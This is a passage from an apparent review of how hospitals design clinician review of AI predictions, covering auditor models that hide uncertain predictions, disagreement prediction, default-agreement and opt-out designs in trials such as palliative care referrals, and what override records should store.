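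Designers also have to make a hidden prediction look different from a low one. On a screen that shows only high scores, a blank could mean that the score is low or that it was hidden. The problem is worse on a worklist, because hiding a patient's score may remove the patient from the list and so from review. A safer design would keep the patient on the list and mark the score as unavailable, although the respiratory trial suggests that even an explicit message can mislead.

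### Auditor models

A live system has to decide which predictions to hide before the correct diagnosis is known. One option is to use an auditor model, a second model that estimates whether the first is likely to be wrong or highly uncertain about a patient. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) tested three auditors on emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. One task was to predict at triage, when patients are first sorted by urgency, who would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The other was to predict at discharge who would return within 30 days.

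No clinician took part. The researchers took each patient's original triage score or discharge decision from the record and applied two rules to simulate a response to the model:

- The simulated clinician always accepted the prediction if the patient was elderly, took several medications, had at least five chronic conditions or arrived with a severe complaint. For everybody else, the clinician accepted it 20% of the time.
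- The clinician changed a decision only when the model predicted a worse outcome than the clinician had expected.

The first rule draws on research into how clinicians respond to conventional alerts, so it borrows from another kind of technology. The researchers varied the 20% rate and found largely the same pattern. The table gives the AUC for each arrangement:

| Task | Model alone | Clinician alone | All predictions shown | Some hidden (three auditors) |
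|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773 to 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806 to 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905 to 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885 to 0.917 |

Hiding predictions lost most of the model's benefit at triage, where the model was better than the clinicians, but prevented most of the harm it would have done at discharge, where the clinicians were better. In the Boston discharge data, however, clinicians did worse with every auditor than with no model, so switching the model off would have been the best choice.

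An auditor can do the most harm when the model is excellent. Brown and colleagues also simulated a model that gave the correct answer 95% of the time. In triage at Vanderbilt, showing all of its predictions produced an AUC of 0.941, but adding an auditor lowered this to between 0.772 and 0.842. The auditor with the lowest AUC only matched the clinicians alone, so it must have hidden nearly every prediction that would have changed a decision.

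The discharge results are somewhat suspect because an AUC above 0.9 is remarkably high for judging who will return within a month, and about half of the patients count as having returned. The clinicians' decisions may overlap with the outcome used to judge them, which would exaggerate their advantage over the model.

The way clinicians were simulated also meant that the results could not show an increase in missed treatment, even if real clinicians would have missed more. The simulated clinician ignored every reassuring prediction, so the model could not lead anyone to miss a sick patient. When the auditor hid a prediction, the clinician's original decision stood, an assumption that failed in the respiratory trial.

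An auditor may also hide more predictions for one group of patients if the model is less accurate for that group, denying those patients the benefit of the tool. With the realistic model, Brown and colleagues found that hiding predictions often narrowed the differences in error rates by race, age and sex compared with showing everything. But they warn that an auditor needs regular updating because it may stop detecting errors when the patients or the model's performance change. Clinicians might also come to trust whatever predictions remain on the screen because they believe the auditor has already checked them.

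### Predicting where a clinician will disagree

A hospital usually learns whether a clinician accepted a prediction long before it learns whether the prediction was right, if it ever does. This makes disagreement easier to model than error. In *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023) compared the findings of DrAid, a chest X-ray tool in routine use at Nam Dinh Hospital in Vietnam, with the radiologist's final report for 9,775 patients.

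The average disagreement rate across findings was 6.5% according to the article's text, although the rates listed for individual findings average 5.3%. The variation between findings matters more than the average. The radiologist and the tool disagreed about a collapsed lung in 1.2% of patients, and about whether the X-ray showed any abnormality in 26.6%.

Some disagreements are easy to predict without a second model. DrAid flagged a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs) in nearly 12% of the patients whose reports did not mention one. Based on the published rates, the radiologist must have rejected about 86% of all DrAid's flags for this finding. In such a case, it is better to fix the tool or raise its threshold for that finding than to ask for another careful review each time.

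The researchers propose to sort each finding into one of four categories:

| Category | Findings it contains | What the radiologist must do |
|---|---|---|
| Review required | Urgent, disagreement expected | Answer yes or no before submitting the report |
| Quick access | Less urgent, disagreement expected | Look, and add the finding if it is present |
| Automatic inclusion | Marked present by the AI, agreement expected | Remove the finding if it is wrong |
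| Searchable | Marked absent by the AI, agreement expected | Nothing, unless she wants to add it |

The screen would hide the AI's answer for findings that require review, so the radiologist would have to form her own. If she then disagreed with the AI about an urgent finding, and another model rated the AI's prediction as trustworthy, the system would request a second opinion. The second reader would see only a neutral question about whether the patient has the finding.

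Sanchez and colleagues estimate that this arrangement would reduce the radiologist's burden by 4.8%, even if 5% of the disagreements about urgent findings went to a second reader. They had not built the disagreement model, so they assumed that it would detect 80% of disagreements and wrongly predict disagreement in 3% of other cases. They also chose their own values for the burden of each click, search and look at the image. Their baseline represents about 30 seconds of work, so the saving would be about 1.5 seconds, which is too small to rely on when the inputs are guesses.

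False alarms from the disagreement model are a particular problem because disagreement is rare. At the assumed accuracy, about 65% of its warnings would be correct if the disagreement rate were 6.5%, but only about 42% would be correct at 2.6%, the median rate across findings.

One radiologist had read more than 99% of the X-rays, so a model trained on these records would largely learn one person's habits. A clinician's disagreement also doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a comparative study from Singapore, the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants, 63% of those with senior residents and 67% of those with junior residents. In most of the cases where the AI was right, the reader had missed a cancer.

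Expected agreement can be just as misleading. If automation bias leads a radiologist to accept a certain kind of false finding, the system will record her acceptance as agreement and put similar findings in the category she gives less attention. Disagreement prediction is therefore better at organising the errors clinicians already notice than at finding the ones they accept. A hospital that uses it should also estimate the model's error rate from a source other than its clinicians' past answers.

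### Assigning a case to the clinician or to the AI

All of these methods assume that a clinician who sees a good prediction will do better than the clinician or the model alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this assumption in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists read the X-rays in blocks, with or without the AI's estimates and with or without the patient's clinical history. Five chest specialists supplied the reference diagnoses.

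The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but it did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and worsened when its estimate was in the middle of the range. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

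Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists combined the two opinions. In simplified form:

log odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds without AI

A radiologist who perfectly combined the AI's evidence with her own opinion would give each a weight of 1, and would count only the AI evidence that she had not already used. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologist's own opinion, so radiologists gave the AI much less weight than themselves. They also treated the AI's evidence as entirely new, although it came from the same X-ray they had read.

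Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding, and the AI's estimate for one patient is 40%. That multiplies the odds by six, from 1:9 to 2:3. A radiologist has already seen a shadow on the X-ray, read the patient's history and estimated 5%. With the estimated weights, she moves to about 11% (leaving out a constant in the full model). But if the AI's estimate was based on the same shadow, it gave her no new information, and 5% was still the best estimate. Radiologists can therefore put too little weight on the AI overall and still move too far towards it in particular cases.

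The researchers then worked out who should read each case, given the AI's estimate. Their rule picks the AI, the radiologist, or the radiologist with the AI, whichever has the lowest value of

cost of a missed diagnosis × expected harm from errors + cost of the radiologist's time

Expected harm is measured in missed diagnoses, with an unnecessary follow-up counted as about half of one. An AI reading is free, while a radiologist's reading costs $10 per patient with or without AI help, because the help made readings slightly slower instead of saving time. For example, if radiologists would prevent the equivalent of two missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients, having them read all 1,000 cases costs $10,000, which is worth paying only if a missed diagnosis costs more than $5,000.

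Under this rule, most cases go to the AI alone or to the radiologist alone, because the AI does better alone when it is confident and the radiologist does better alone when it is not. Many more cases would go to the radiologist with AI if radiologists combined the two kinds of evidence correctly, so training or a better display could change the result. The best assignment also depends on the task, since the combination did best in the knee experiment.

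Few hospitals could adopt the whole rule, because approved tools seldom work without a clinician. They could adopt part of it by showing only confident predictions, but this would differ from Agarwal's experiment, where radiologists had no AI during their unaided blocks. Radiologists using a selective system would notice when a prediction was missing and could learn that this marks an uncertain case. Given the results on deferral, a hospital can't assume that they would read these cases as well as they do unaided. Sorting the cases into separate lists before anyone opens them would come closer to the experiment, though none of these studies tested this.

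## Setting agreement as the default

Once a hospital has chosen which predictions to send for review, it needs a rule for the ones that nobody answers. A clinician may be busy or off duty, or she may look at a prediction and see no reason to respond. The hospital can treat her silence as a missing answer or as agreement, and this choice affects how many errors get through and how reliable the review records are.

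### Four ways to accept a prediction

Mayo's primary care screen uses active confirmation, in which a prediction stays unaccepted until the clinician confirms it. The other three designs treat agreement as the default and require progressively less of the clinician.

A pre-ticked "agree" box still requires the reviewer to open the page and sign. If she never opens it, the prediction stays unsigned. With a time limit, the hospital notifies her and counts the prediction as accepted if she doesn't object in time, perhaps within 24 hours, whether or not she saw the notice. With no notice, the prediction takes effect at once, and she learns of it only if she looks for it.

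Hospitals already accept most low scores without notifying clinicians, so this default is less extreme than it sounds. In Mayo's weekly ranking, the model's score stood for every patient below the top 40, and no clinician was notified.

Defaults save very few clicks. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 predictions, a real review takes 2 minutes, and each confirming click or signature takes 5 seconds. The pre-ticked page holds ten predictions, so one signature covers all ten. Clinicians really review 300 of the 1,000 and wave the rest through:

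| Design | If the clinician does nothing | Time spent confirming | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active confirmation | The prediction stays unconfirmed | 83 minutes | 11.4 hours |
| Pre-ticked "agree" | The page stays unsigned | 8 minutes | 10.1 hours |
| Time limit | The prediction counts as accepted when time runs out | None | 10 hours |
| No notice | The prediction counts as accepted at once | None | None, since nobody reviews anything |

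Replacing active confirmation with a time limit saves less than an hour and a half. Reviewing the other 700 predictions would take more than 23 hours, so nearly all of the time a hospital can save comes from leaving predictions unread. The first three rows of the table all assume 300 real reviews, to isolate the time spent clicking. In practice, clinicians would probably read less as the design required less of them.

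### Why defaults hold

Defaults strongly influence what clinicians order. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of small design changes in hospital record systems. All nine changes that altered a default had the intended effect, although none of the studies testing them had a low risk of bias.

One of the nine is unusually convincing because the hospital switched the default on and then off again. After a platelet transfusion, a doctor can order a platelet count to see whether it worked. Doctors ordered the count for 7% of patients when the box was optional and for 59.4% when it was pre-ticked. After the hospital reversed the change, the rate fell to 7.5%. If doctors had come to believe the count was useful, some would presumably have kept ordering it, so the default apparently changed their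 orders without changing their opinion of the test.

Effort is part of the explanation. *Effect of a Default Order vs an Alert* (Mehta, Torgersen and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of prompting hepatitis C tests for 7,634 patients at two Philadelphia hospitals. The first was an interruptive alert with the options "order" and "do not order". The second was a pre-ticked order in the admission order set, the bundle of orders that clinicians already complete for each new patient. Clinicians ordered the test for 42.4% of patients with the alert and 80.5% with the pre-ticked order. Test completion rose from 38.1% to 69.9% of patients.

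The two hospitals introduced the pre-ticked order at different times, which helps separate the effect of the default from other changes. In the middle period, hospital A kept its alert but reworded it to match the pre-ticked order, and its ordering rate rose from 41.5% to 47.5%. Hospital B introduced the pre-ticked order, and its rate rose from 34.5% to 76.9%. The new wording and the passage of time therefore explain little of hospital B's increase. Mehta and colleagues point out that the order went ahead unless someone removed it, that it was part of a form clinicians were already completing, and that it took fewer clicks. The trial can't show how much each of these contributed. Clinicians also had to give a reason for removing the order, so refusing it took more work than accepting it.

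This trial comes closest to comparing active confirmation with a pre-ticked answer. Clinicians who had to choose ordered the test for 42% of patients, so the later 80% shouldn't be interpreted as the share for whom they thought it worthwhile. The 42% isn't a pure measure of judgement either, since some clinicians probably chose "do not order" just to close the window.

Clinicians may also take a default as advice. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2023), in *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, interviewed 16 ear, nose and throat surgeons in Michigan, 11 of them trainees. Their hospital had lowered the default opioid prescription after tonsil surgery in adolescents and young adults from 30 doses to 12 without announcing it. Compared with a control group, the share of prescriptions for exactly 12 doses rose by 45.3 percentage points, while patients'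 reports of pain control did not change. Several surgeons said that a default indicates the appropriate amount. "We're very hardwired to believe Epic," said one trainee, referring to the record system. A senior surgeon thought this applied to busy trainees but not to himself or herself.

None of the 16 surgeons interviewed had noticed the change, although 10 had written at least one prescription for 12 doses. Several believed the new default had made no difference to their prescribing. These surgeons had signed the prescriptions themselves, so a signature on a pre-ticked page doesn't prove that the signer noticed what was on it. The interviews took place about a year after the change, so some surgeons may have noticed it at the time and forgotten.

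A default can change the most common choice without changing the average. In another study that Raban and colleagues reviewed, a new default raised the share of discharge prescriptions that were for 10 opioid tablets from 20.6% to 43.3%, but the average number of tablets did not change. Showing alternatives may also weaken a default. In a trial reported by Medical Economics (2025), physicians who saw several suitable alternatives were more likely to depart from the existing plan.

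A clinician may also accept a prediction despite doubting it, because departing from it has its own drawbacks. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this situation mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. One of their examples is a doctor who fears the consequences of deviating from recommended procedures. They show that such a decision-maker responds too strongly to the recommendation, and that withholding some recommendations can improve decisions.

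The earlier condition for a worthwhile override illustrates the idea in simplified form. Let q again be the chance that the override is right, and add a personal cost k for going against the default:

q × benefit > (1 − q) × harm + k

If a correct override saves 10 minutes, a wrong one wastes 10 and k is zero, the clinician should object whenever q is above 50%. If typing, explanation or worry raises k to the equivalent of 4 minutes, she will object only when q is above 70%. If she then thinks there is a 60% chance that the prediction is wrong, she will say nothing, and the default will record her as agreeing.

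### Default referrals to palliative care

The largest trial of a default in this field, reported in *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024), included people aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure at 11 American hospitals between 2016 and 2018. The hospitals switched in random order from usual care, in which clinicians ordered a consultation if they wanted one, to a system that ordered it automatically. Clinicians received an alert about the order and had up to 24 hours to cancel it, according to *Randomized Evaluation of Default Access to Palliative Services (REDAPS)*, a summary by the PAIR Center, which ran the trial. Patients and families could also decline the consultation.

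The main analysis covered 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours. With default orders, 43.9% of patients received a consultation, compared with 16.6% under usual care, and the consultations happened 1.2 days earlier on average. Length of stay, the trial's main outcome, did not change. Patients in the default group were more likely to leave hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order or to go into hospice care. Rates of death in hospital were about the same in both groups.

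Clinicians cancelled only 9.6% of the default orders, as Healio's *Default palliative care orders help more patients with COPD receive consultation* (2024) reports, and for 53.1% of those cancellations they stated that the patient had no palliative care needs at the time. That makes a non-cancellation rate of about 90%, but it would be wrong to conclude that clinicians thought 90% of these patients needed a consultation. Under usual care, when a consultation required an order, five in six patients did not get one. If silence means agreement with the consultation in one group, it ought to mean agreement with no consultation in the other. For up to three-quarters of patients, clinicians would probably have left either default in place. (The exact share is uncertain because the usual-care figure counts completed consultations, not orders.)

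Interviews with 28 hospitalists at seven of the hospitals suggest why doctors let the orders stand. The hospitalists were more willing to accept a consultation for patients with dementia when the disease was very advanced, treatment was aggressive, or the family and the clinical team disagreed about the goals of care. The PAIR Center also lists the hospitalists' limited time and, for some, a lack of confidence in their own palliative care skills as strong reasons for consulting. A doctor with no time for a difficult conversation has good reason to let the order stand, but the hospital can't learn from her decision whether the predicted risk is correct.

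An uncancelled order didn't guarantee a consultation either. More than half of the patients in the default group had none. HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain* suggests that staffing may be the reason. For the estimated 27.3% of patients who would have a consultation only because of the default, the median stay was 9.6% shorter. An effect of that size in about a quarter of patients could easily go undetected in the overall result, which was compatible with anything from a 3.5% shorter to a 2.5% longer stay. But nobody can identify these patients, so the estimate depends on statistical assumptions that the main comparison doesn't need.

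Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested a time limit for opting out of referrals at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee, with 562 patients who had advanced lung or digestive cancers. Every Sunday, an algorithm searched the records for patients due in the coming week. It used a points score based on national guidelines, not a machine-learning model. Research staff then checked the charts and removed patients with inaccurate scores, among others. At seven randomly chosen clinics, the patient's clinician received a message explaining the referral and had 48 hours to opt out by replying with a reason. If the clinician did not opt out, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a visit.

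Clinicians opted out for 31 of the 296 patients (10.5%). Among the remaining 265 patients, 166 accepted the nurse's offer. Of all 296 patients at these clinics, 130 (43.9%) completed a visit within 12 weeks, compared with 22 of 266 (8.3%) at the other clinics. Among patients who died, 6 of 92 at these clinics had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 14 of 87 at the other clinics. Quality of life did not measurably differ, but about half of the follow-up surveys were missing.

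The most common reason for opting out, given for 12 patients, was that the patient's symptoms or general condition didn't justify a referral. Parikh and colleagues found no meaningful differences in recorded characteristics between patients whose clinicians opted out and the rest. Clinicians may have known things that the record did not contain, or their choices may have been fairly haphazard. Thirty-one opt-outs are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

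The result reflects the whole programme, and the nurse's call may have mattered as much as the default. The nurse also introduced palliative care to the patient, which the oncologist would otherwise have to do. For review design, it matters that the programme had other checks besides the clinician's chance to object. A staff member had already compared the score with the chart, and more than a third of the patients whose clinicians had not objected later declined the visit.

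### Reminders sent by default

The cancer worklist at the University of Pennsylvania, mentioned earlier, used a machine-learning model, which these two trials did not. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tested it with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*. Each clinician's weekly list named up to six patients whose predicted risk of dying within 180 days was at least 10%. Each name had a checkbox for opting out of a reminder. Clinicians received a text message on the morning of the patient's appointment suggesting a conversation about serious illness, unless they had ticked the box or recently had that conversation.

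Clinicians documented such conversations in 3.6% of appointments with high-risk patients before the programme and 15.2% with it. The default covered only the text reminder, which clinicians received unless they opted out. They still had to hold the conversation themselves. About 85% of these appointments under the programme had no documented conversation, so a hospital that treated an unticked opt-out box as agreement with the prediction would have greatly overstated how often clinicians acted on it.

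Manz and colleagues say their trial cannot separate the effects of its components, but they suggest that the default text reminders may have mattered most. The weekly emails comparing clinicians' number of conversations with their colleagues' can't explain the whole increase, because clinicians had already been receiving them for about a year before the trial, although the programme did change their content. This gives the suggestion some support, but the list of names was also new and might have worked without the reminders.

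*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a later study that followed the programme for 40 weeks, points the other way. The conversation rate for high-risk patients was still 13.5%, against 3.4% in the control period. The rate for patients whom the model had not flagged also rose, from 0.9% to 3.0%. No reminders went out for these patients, so something other than a text about the particular patient must have caused the rise. Clinicians may have taken more notice of the emails, or reminders about some patients may have made them think about others. Either way, the default's share of the effect remains unknown.

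### From an action to a prediction

All of these trials set a default for an action (an order, a prescription, a referral or a reminder), not for agreement with a prediction. A doctor who thinks a patient's predicted risk of death is far too high can still reasonably accept a palliative care consultation, because it might help anyway and the specialist will form an independent opinion. If the hospital records her acceptance as "agrees with 40% risk", it attributes to her a judgement she may never have made.

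No trial appears to have tested default agreement with a model's predictions. Such a trial would require clinicians to respond to a random half of the predictions, let the other half stand unless someone objected, and count the wrong predictions left uncorrected in each half. Raban and colleagues excluded machine-learning studies from their review, so the absence of such a trial there is not evidence that none exists, but none of the trials described here made this comparison.

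The closest live evidence comes from tools that estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. In a trial at six sites, radiologists could accept or modify an AI estimate. According to Radiology Business' *AI improves radiologists’ skeletal-age assessment accuracy while reducing interpretation times*, their estimates differed from the reference by 5.4 months with the AI and 6 months without it, and the median reading time fell from 142 to 102 seconds. Because the trial compared having an AI estimate with not having one, it can't show whether radiologists would have caught more of the AI's errors if they had needed to confirm each estimate.

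Another bone-age tool, BoneXpert, comes closer to acceptance with no notice because its makers designed it to replace the radiologist's reading. Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues (2022) surveyed 282 European radiologists in departments that used it for *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology*, and 97 replied. The share who took more than two minutes for each bone age fell from 86% before their departments installed the tool to 21% afterwards, so at least some radiologists still spent time on an answer the tool could give without them. The figures are the radiologists' own estimates, and the team included the tool's manufacturer.

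In the electrocardiogram study described earlier, doctors let a quarter of the wrong printed diagnoses stand. This finding from an older technology is a reason for caution about setting agreement as the default. But the study made no comparison with a design that required doctors to deliberately confirm each diagnosis, and they might have accepted as many wrong ones that way.

Setting agreement as the default would probably raise the recorded acceptance of predictions, because effort and inattention affect how clinicians respond to predictions as much as how they prescribe. Clinicians could be accepting more correct predictions, more incorrect ones or both, and the trials of default actions can't be used to determine which.

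### What the log would show

The records of a system that defaults to agreement won't settle the question either. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong. Clinicians actually review 30% of the 1,000, chosen without regard to which are wrong. As in the earlier example, review catches 60% of the errors it covers and makes 2% of the correct predictions wrong.

The 300 reviewed predictions include 30 wrong ones and 270 right ones. Clinicians correct 18 of the 30 and wrongly change about 5 of the 270, so they enter about 23 overrides. The log records the other 977 predictions as accepted, an agreement rate of 97.7%. Yet about 87 predictions are still wrong, down from 100 before review: 70 that nobody reviewed, 12 that a reviewer missed and 5 that were right until a reviewer changed them.

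With p, d and f as before (the chance that a prediction is wrong, that a review catches the error and that a review spoils a correct prediction), and s for the share of predictions that clinicians really review:

recorded agreement = 1 − s × [p·d + (1 − p)·f]

share still wrong = p − s × [p·d − (1 − p)·f]

Both fall as s rises, so more review makes the log look worse and the predictions better:

| Really reviewed | Overrides | Recorded agreement | Predictions still wrong |
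|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 30% | 23 | 97.7% | 87 |
| 60% | 47 | 95.3% | 75 |
| All | 78 | 92.2% | 58 |

A manager who measured quality by agreement would prefer the top row. The same 97.7% could also come from a far better model. If clinicians reviewed every prediction and only 6 in 1,000 were wrong, they would enter about the same number of overrides, nearly all of them mistaken.

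*Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which proposes a method for training clinical AI on overrides, describes how this problem could grow once a system learns from its log. If the system shows clinicians fewer cases of a certain kind, they have fewer chances to object, and the data that would have corrected the system disappear. Override rates stay low and the model's internal measures look good while the model fails an important group of patients. The paper presents this as a danger to monitor and does not report observing it in a hospital.

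### When silence can count

The least a hospital can do is to record whether a clinician opened a prediction separately from whether she accepted it. In the example, the log would then show 300 predictions opened, 23 overridden and 700 never opened. The override rate among the opened predictions is 7.8%, and a hospital that knows d and f can work back to the model's error rate:

p = (override rate among reviewed predictions − f) ÷ (d − f)

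Here the formula gives (0.078 − 0.02) ÷ (0.60 − 0.02), or 10%, which is correct. The estimate is unreliable, however, because clinicians can open a prediction without reviewing it, much as the surgeons in Michigan signed prescriptions without noticing the dose. If they opened 600 predictions but only glanced at half of them, the override rate would be 3.9% and the formula would give an error rate of about 3%, a third of the true figure. Clinicians may also open the predictions that already look odd to them, which would push the estimate up. A hospital therefore needs a random audit sample to find d, f and p. The "opened" record is still useful because it sets an upper limit on how many predictions clinicians reviewed.

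Unanswered predictions should keep their own label, such as "no response", even if the hospital acts on them. Johns Hopkins clinicians answered 73% of sepsis alerts within three hours. They dismissed 62% of the alerts they answered. If the hospitals had counted silence as agreement after three hours, their records would have listed about 8,500 unanswered alerts as confirmed cases of sepsis.

Courtright and Parikh allowed 24 and 48 hours for decisions that could wait that long. The time limit should start only when the prediction reaches somebody on duty, because a doctor who has two days off could otherwise be recorded as accepting every prediction sent to her during that time. No time limit would work for suspected sepsis. A limit long enough to give a busy doctor a fair chance to object would delay treatment, and with a short one, objections would depend mostly on who was free to answer.

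Whether default agreement is acceptable at all depends on what an error costs. By the earlier rule for when a review is worth its time (r minutes, against an error cost of C minutes), leaving predictions unreviewed is the cheaper choice while

C < r ÷ [p·d − (1 − p)·f]

With a 2-minute review and the other values from the example, the limit is about 48 minutes. The next table applies this to the 700 predictions that nobody reviewed:

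| Cost of one error | Effect of leaving 700 predictions unreviewed |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Saves about 9 hours |
| 60 minutes | Loses about 6 hours |
| 300 minutes | Loses about 124 hours |

Default agreement can therefore suit a prediction whose errors do little harm, such as one that leads to an unnecessary phone call. Where a missed error could mean an untreated infection or a lost chance to prevent a death, the hospital should require active confirmation instead. However, reviewers can click without checking the prediction, and a review isn't useful just because an error could cause serious harm. With the same d and f, reviewers would introduce more errors than they removed if the model were wrong less than about 3% of the time. The hospital would then need to make the second check more careful rather than require more clicks.

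It also matters whether the default leads to more care or less. In the palliative care trials, silence led to more attention for the patient, and a specialist, a nurse or the patient could still stop the process. When silence means accepting a low risk score, nothing further happens, so a mistaken score is likely to go unnoticed. A default can also limit exposure to a treatment. One hospital in the review by Raban and colleagues introduced an automatic stop on antibiotic orders after 48 hours, and the use of injected and infused antibiotics fell by 25%. An automatic stop protects patients who no longer need the drug but endangers those who still need it if their doctor forgets to renew the order.

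When the model behind a pre-ticked answer changes, the hospital should announce the change and consider leaving the box unticked until clinicians have reviewed enough of the new predictions. The opioid study suggests that clinicians may not notice if a new version starts to fill in different answers. Some hospitals will also want a written justification from anyone who opts out, but that makes objecting even harder, and disagreeing should take no longer than signing a pre-ticked answer.

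## Designing the correction control and its record

Even if a clinician can disagree as quickly as she can agree, the control should let her specify what she disagrees with. She may think that the model's answer is wrong, that its number is too high, that one of its inputs is false, or that the recommended step doesn't suit the patient. A single "disagree" button records all of these the same way, so nobody can tell them apart afterwards.

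### What the clinician can change

Take an invented patient, a man of 71 in hospital with pneumonia. A model puts his risk of dying within 30 days at 40%. The hospital's threshold is 25%, so the screen suggests a goals-of-care discussion. Much of the score comes from a high lactate result, which can mean that the body's tissues are short of oxygen. But the blood came from another patient, and somebody mislabelled the tube. The man's doctor finds him sitting up and eating, and she doesn't believe the score. The designer can let her change any of four things:

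| What she can change | What she enters | What the developer learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict | "Disagree" | A doctor rejected a score of 40% | How far off she thought it was, and why |
| The risk value | 15% | The direction and size of the disagreement | Why she lowered it |
| A wrong input | "This lactate result isn't his" | The fault lay in the data | What she thinks of the score once the data are right |
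| The action | "No discussion this week" | The prediction led to no action | What she thinks of the risk |

A verdict of "agree" or "disagree" is quick to give and suits a question about the present, such as whether a patient has sepsis, but it works poorly for a probability. If the model predicts 40%, a doctor who would have said 30% and one who would have said 2% both disagree with it, but only the second disagrees with the hospital's decision to flag the patient.

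A new risk value entered by the clinician is more informative, and the hospital can compare it with patient outcomes. However, many clinicians seldom state risks as percentages, and seeing the model's 40% on the screen influences the number they type. Choosing a risk band (under 10%, 10% to 25%, and so on) takes less effort and still records whether the clinician places the patient above or below the threshold.

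Correcting an input can help other patients too, because a mislabelled sample or a missing laboratory code may affect many scores. The model can also be rerun immediately, and if the man's score falls to 18% without the false result, the doctor may have nothing left to dispute. But the correction has to reach the laboratory and the medical record, or the next doctor will read the same false result. The hospital should keep both scores, since a clinician who wanted a lower number could remove inputs until she got one.

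Changing only the action takes the least effort and keeps the hospital from mistaking a decision about care for an opinion about risk. But if the screen allows no other correction, the developer learns almost nothing about the model. A reasonable compromise is to ask about the action every time and show the fields for the risk value and inputs only after the clinician says the prediction is wrong.

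### What the record should hold

A correction is of little use later unless the hospital also knows what the clinician was correcting. The record needs at least seven fields:

| Field | What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The score, the threshold and the time the model ran | A rejected 26% looks the same as a rejected 90% |
| Model version | The version of the model and of its settings | Objections to an old model count against its replacement |
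| Data shown | Input values with their times, missing inputs, explanations and any pre-ticked answer | Nobody can tell what the clinician was looking at |
| Response | Confirmed, adjusted, overrode or gave no response, with old and new values | Silence looks like agreement |
| Reason | One choice from a short list and an optional comment | A postponement looks like an error |
| User | A coded identity and the person's role | One doctor's habits look like faults in the model |
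| Time | When the prediction arrived, when she opened it and when she answered | A late answer looks like an early one |

The system should save a copy of the displayed data when the doctor responds instead of looking them up later. If the laboratory withdraws the false lactate result the next morning, anyone who then rebuilds the screen from the medical record will find a score of 18% and a doctor who apparently objected to it. For the same reason, a second response should go below the first and not replace it.

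The coded identity lets a hospital tell whether 50 corrections came from 50 doctors or from one, without naming them. If the record included names, managers could use it to judge individuals, which Greengrass expects would discourage doctors from recording honest doubts.

### Overrides of a kidney-disease alert

The reason field is the hardest to design, because a list limits the answers people can give. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such list in unusual detail. The alert followed fixed rules rather than a prediction model, and appeared when a primary care doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It offered pre-ticked orders for a blood pressure drug and a blood test, and an optional request for a kidney specialist's advice. Before continuing, the doctor had to accept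 the alert, postpone it to the next visit or give a reason for overriding it.

The alert fired 1,243 times in a year at 15 clinics, and doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%):

| Response | Firings | Share of all firings |
|---|---|---|
| Override: will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 23% |
| Override: will review chart | 188 | 15% |
| Override: will discuss with patient | 179 | 14% |
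| Override: other | 81 | 7% |
| Override: will order different dose | 11 | 1% |
| Postponed: remind me next visit | 182 | 15% |

The three most common reasons account for 650 of the 742 overrides, and none of them is a disagreement with the advice. A doctor who wants a second blood pressure reading before prescribing may well start the drug ten minutes later. Samal and colleagues conclude that the doctors had read and understood the recommendation and had sound clinical reasons to wait.

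That may be too generous, because the list contained no option for disagreement. Doctors who thought the advice was wrong had to choose "other" or a reason that wasn't theirs. Some must also have clicked whatever closed the window fastest. Postponing required no reason, and Samal and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have used it to avoid the question. In 18 of the 182 postponements, the doctor postponed again at a later visit.

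Acceptance was no clearer, because accepting the alert only moved the orders into a cart, where the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors signed 33% to 39% of the orders to start one of the two main types of drug, but only 12% to 14% of the orders to raise the dose of one. They placed an order for the blood test after 28.2% of firings and signed about a third of those orders, so roughly one firing in eleven led to a signed test order. They signed no requests for specialist advice. The kidney alert arrived before the visit had begun, and one doctor typed "Never met him yet." Pre-ticking achieved far more in the hepatitis C trial, where the order was part of a form that doctors were already completing.

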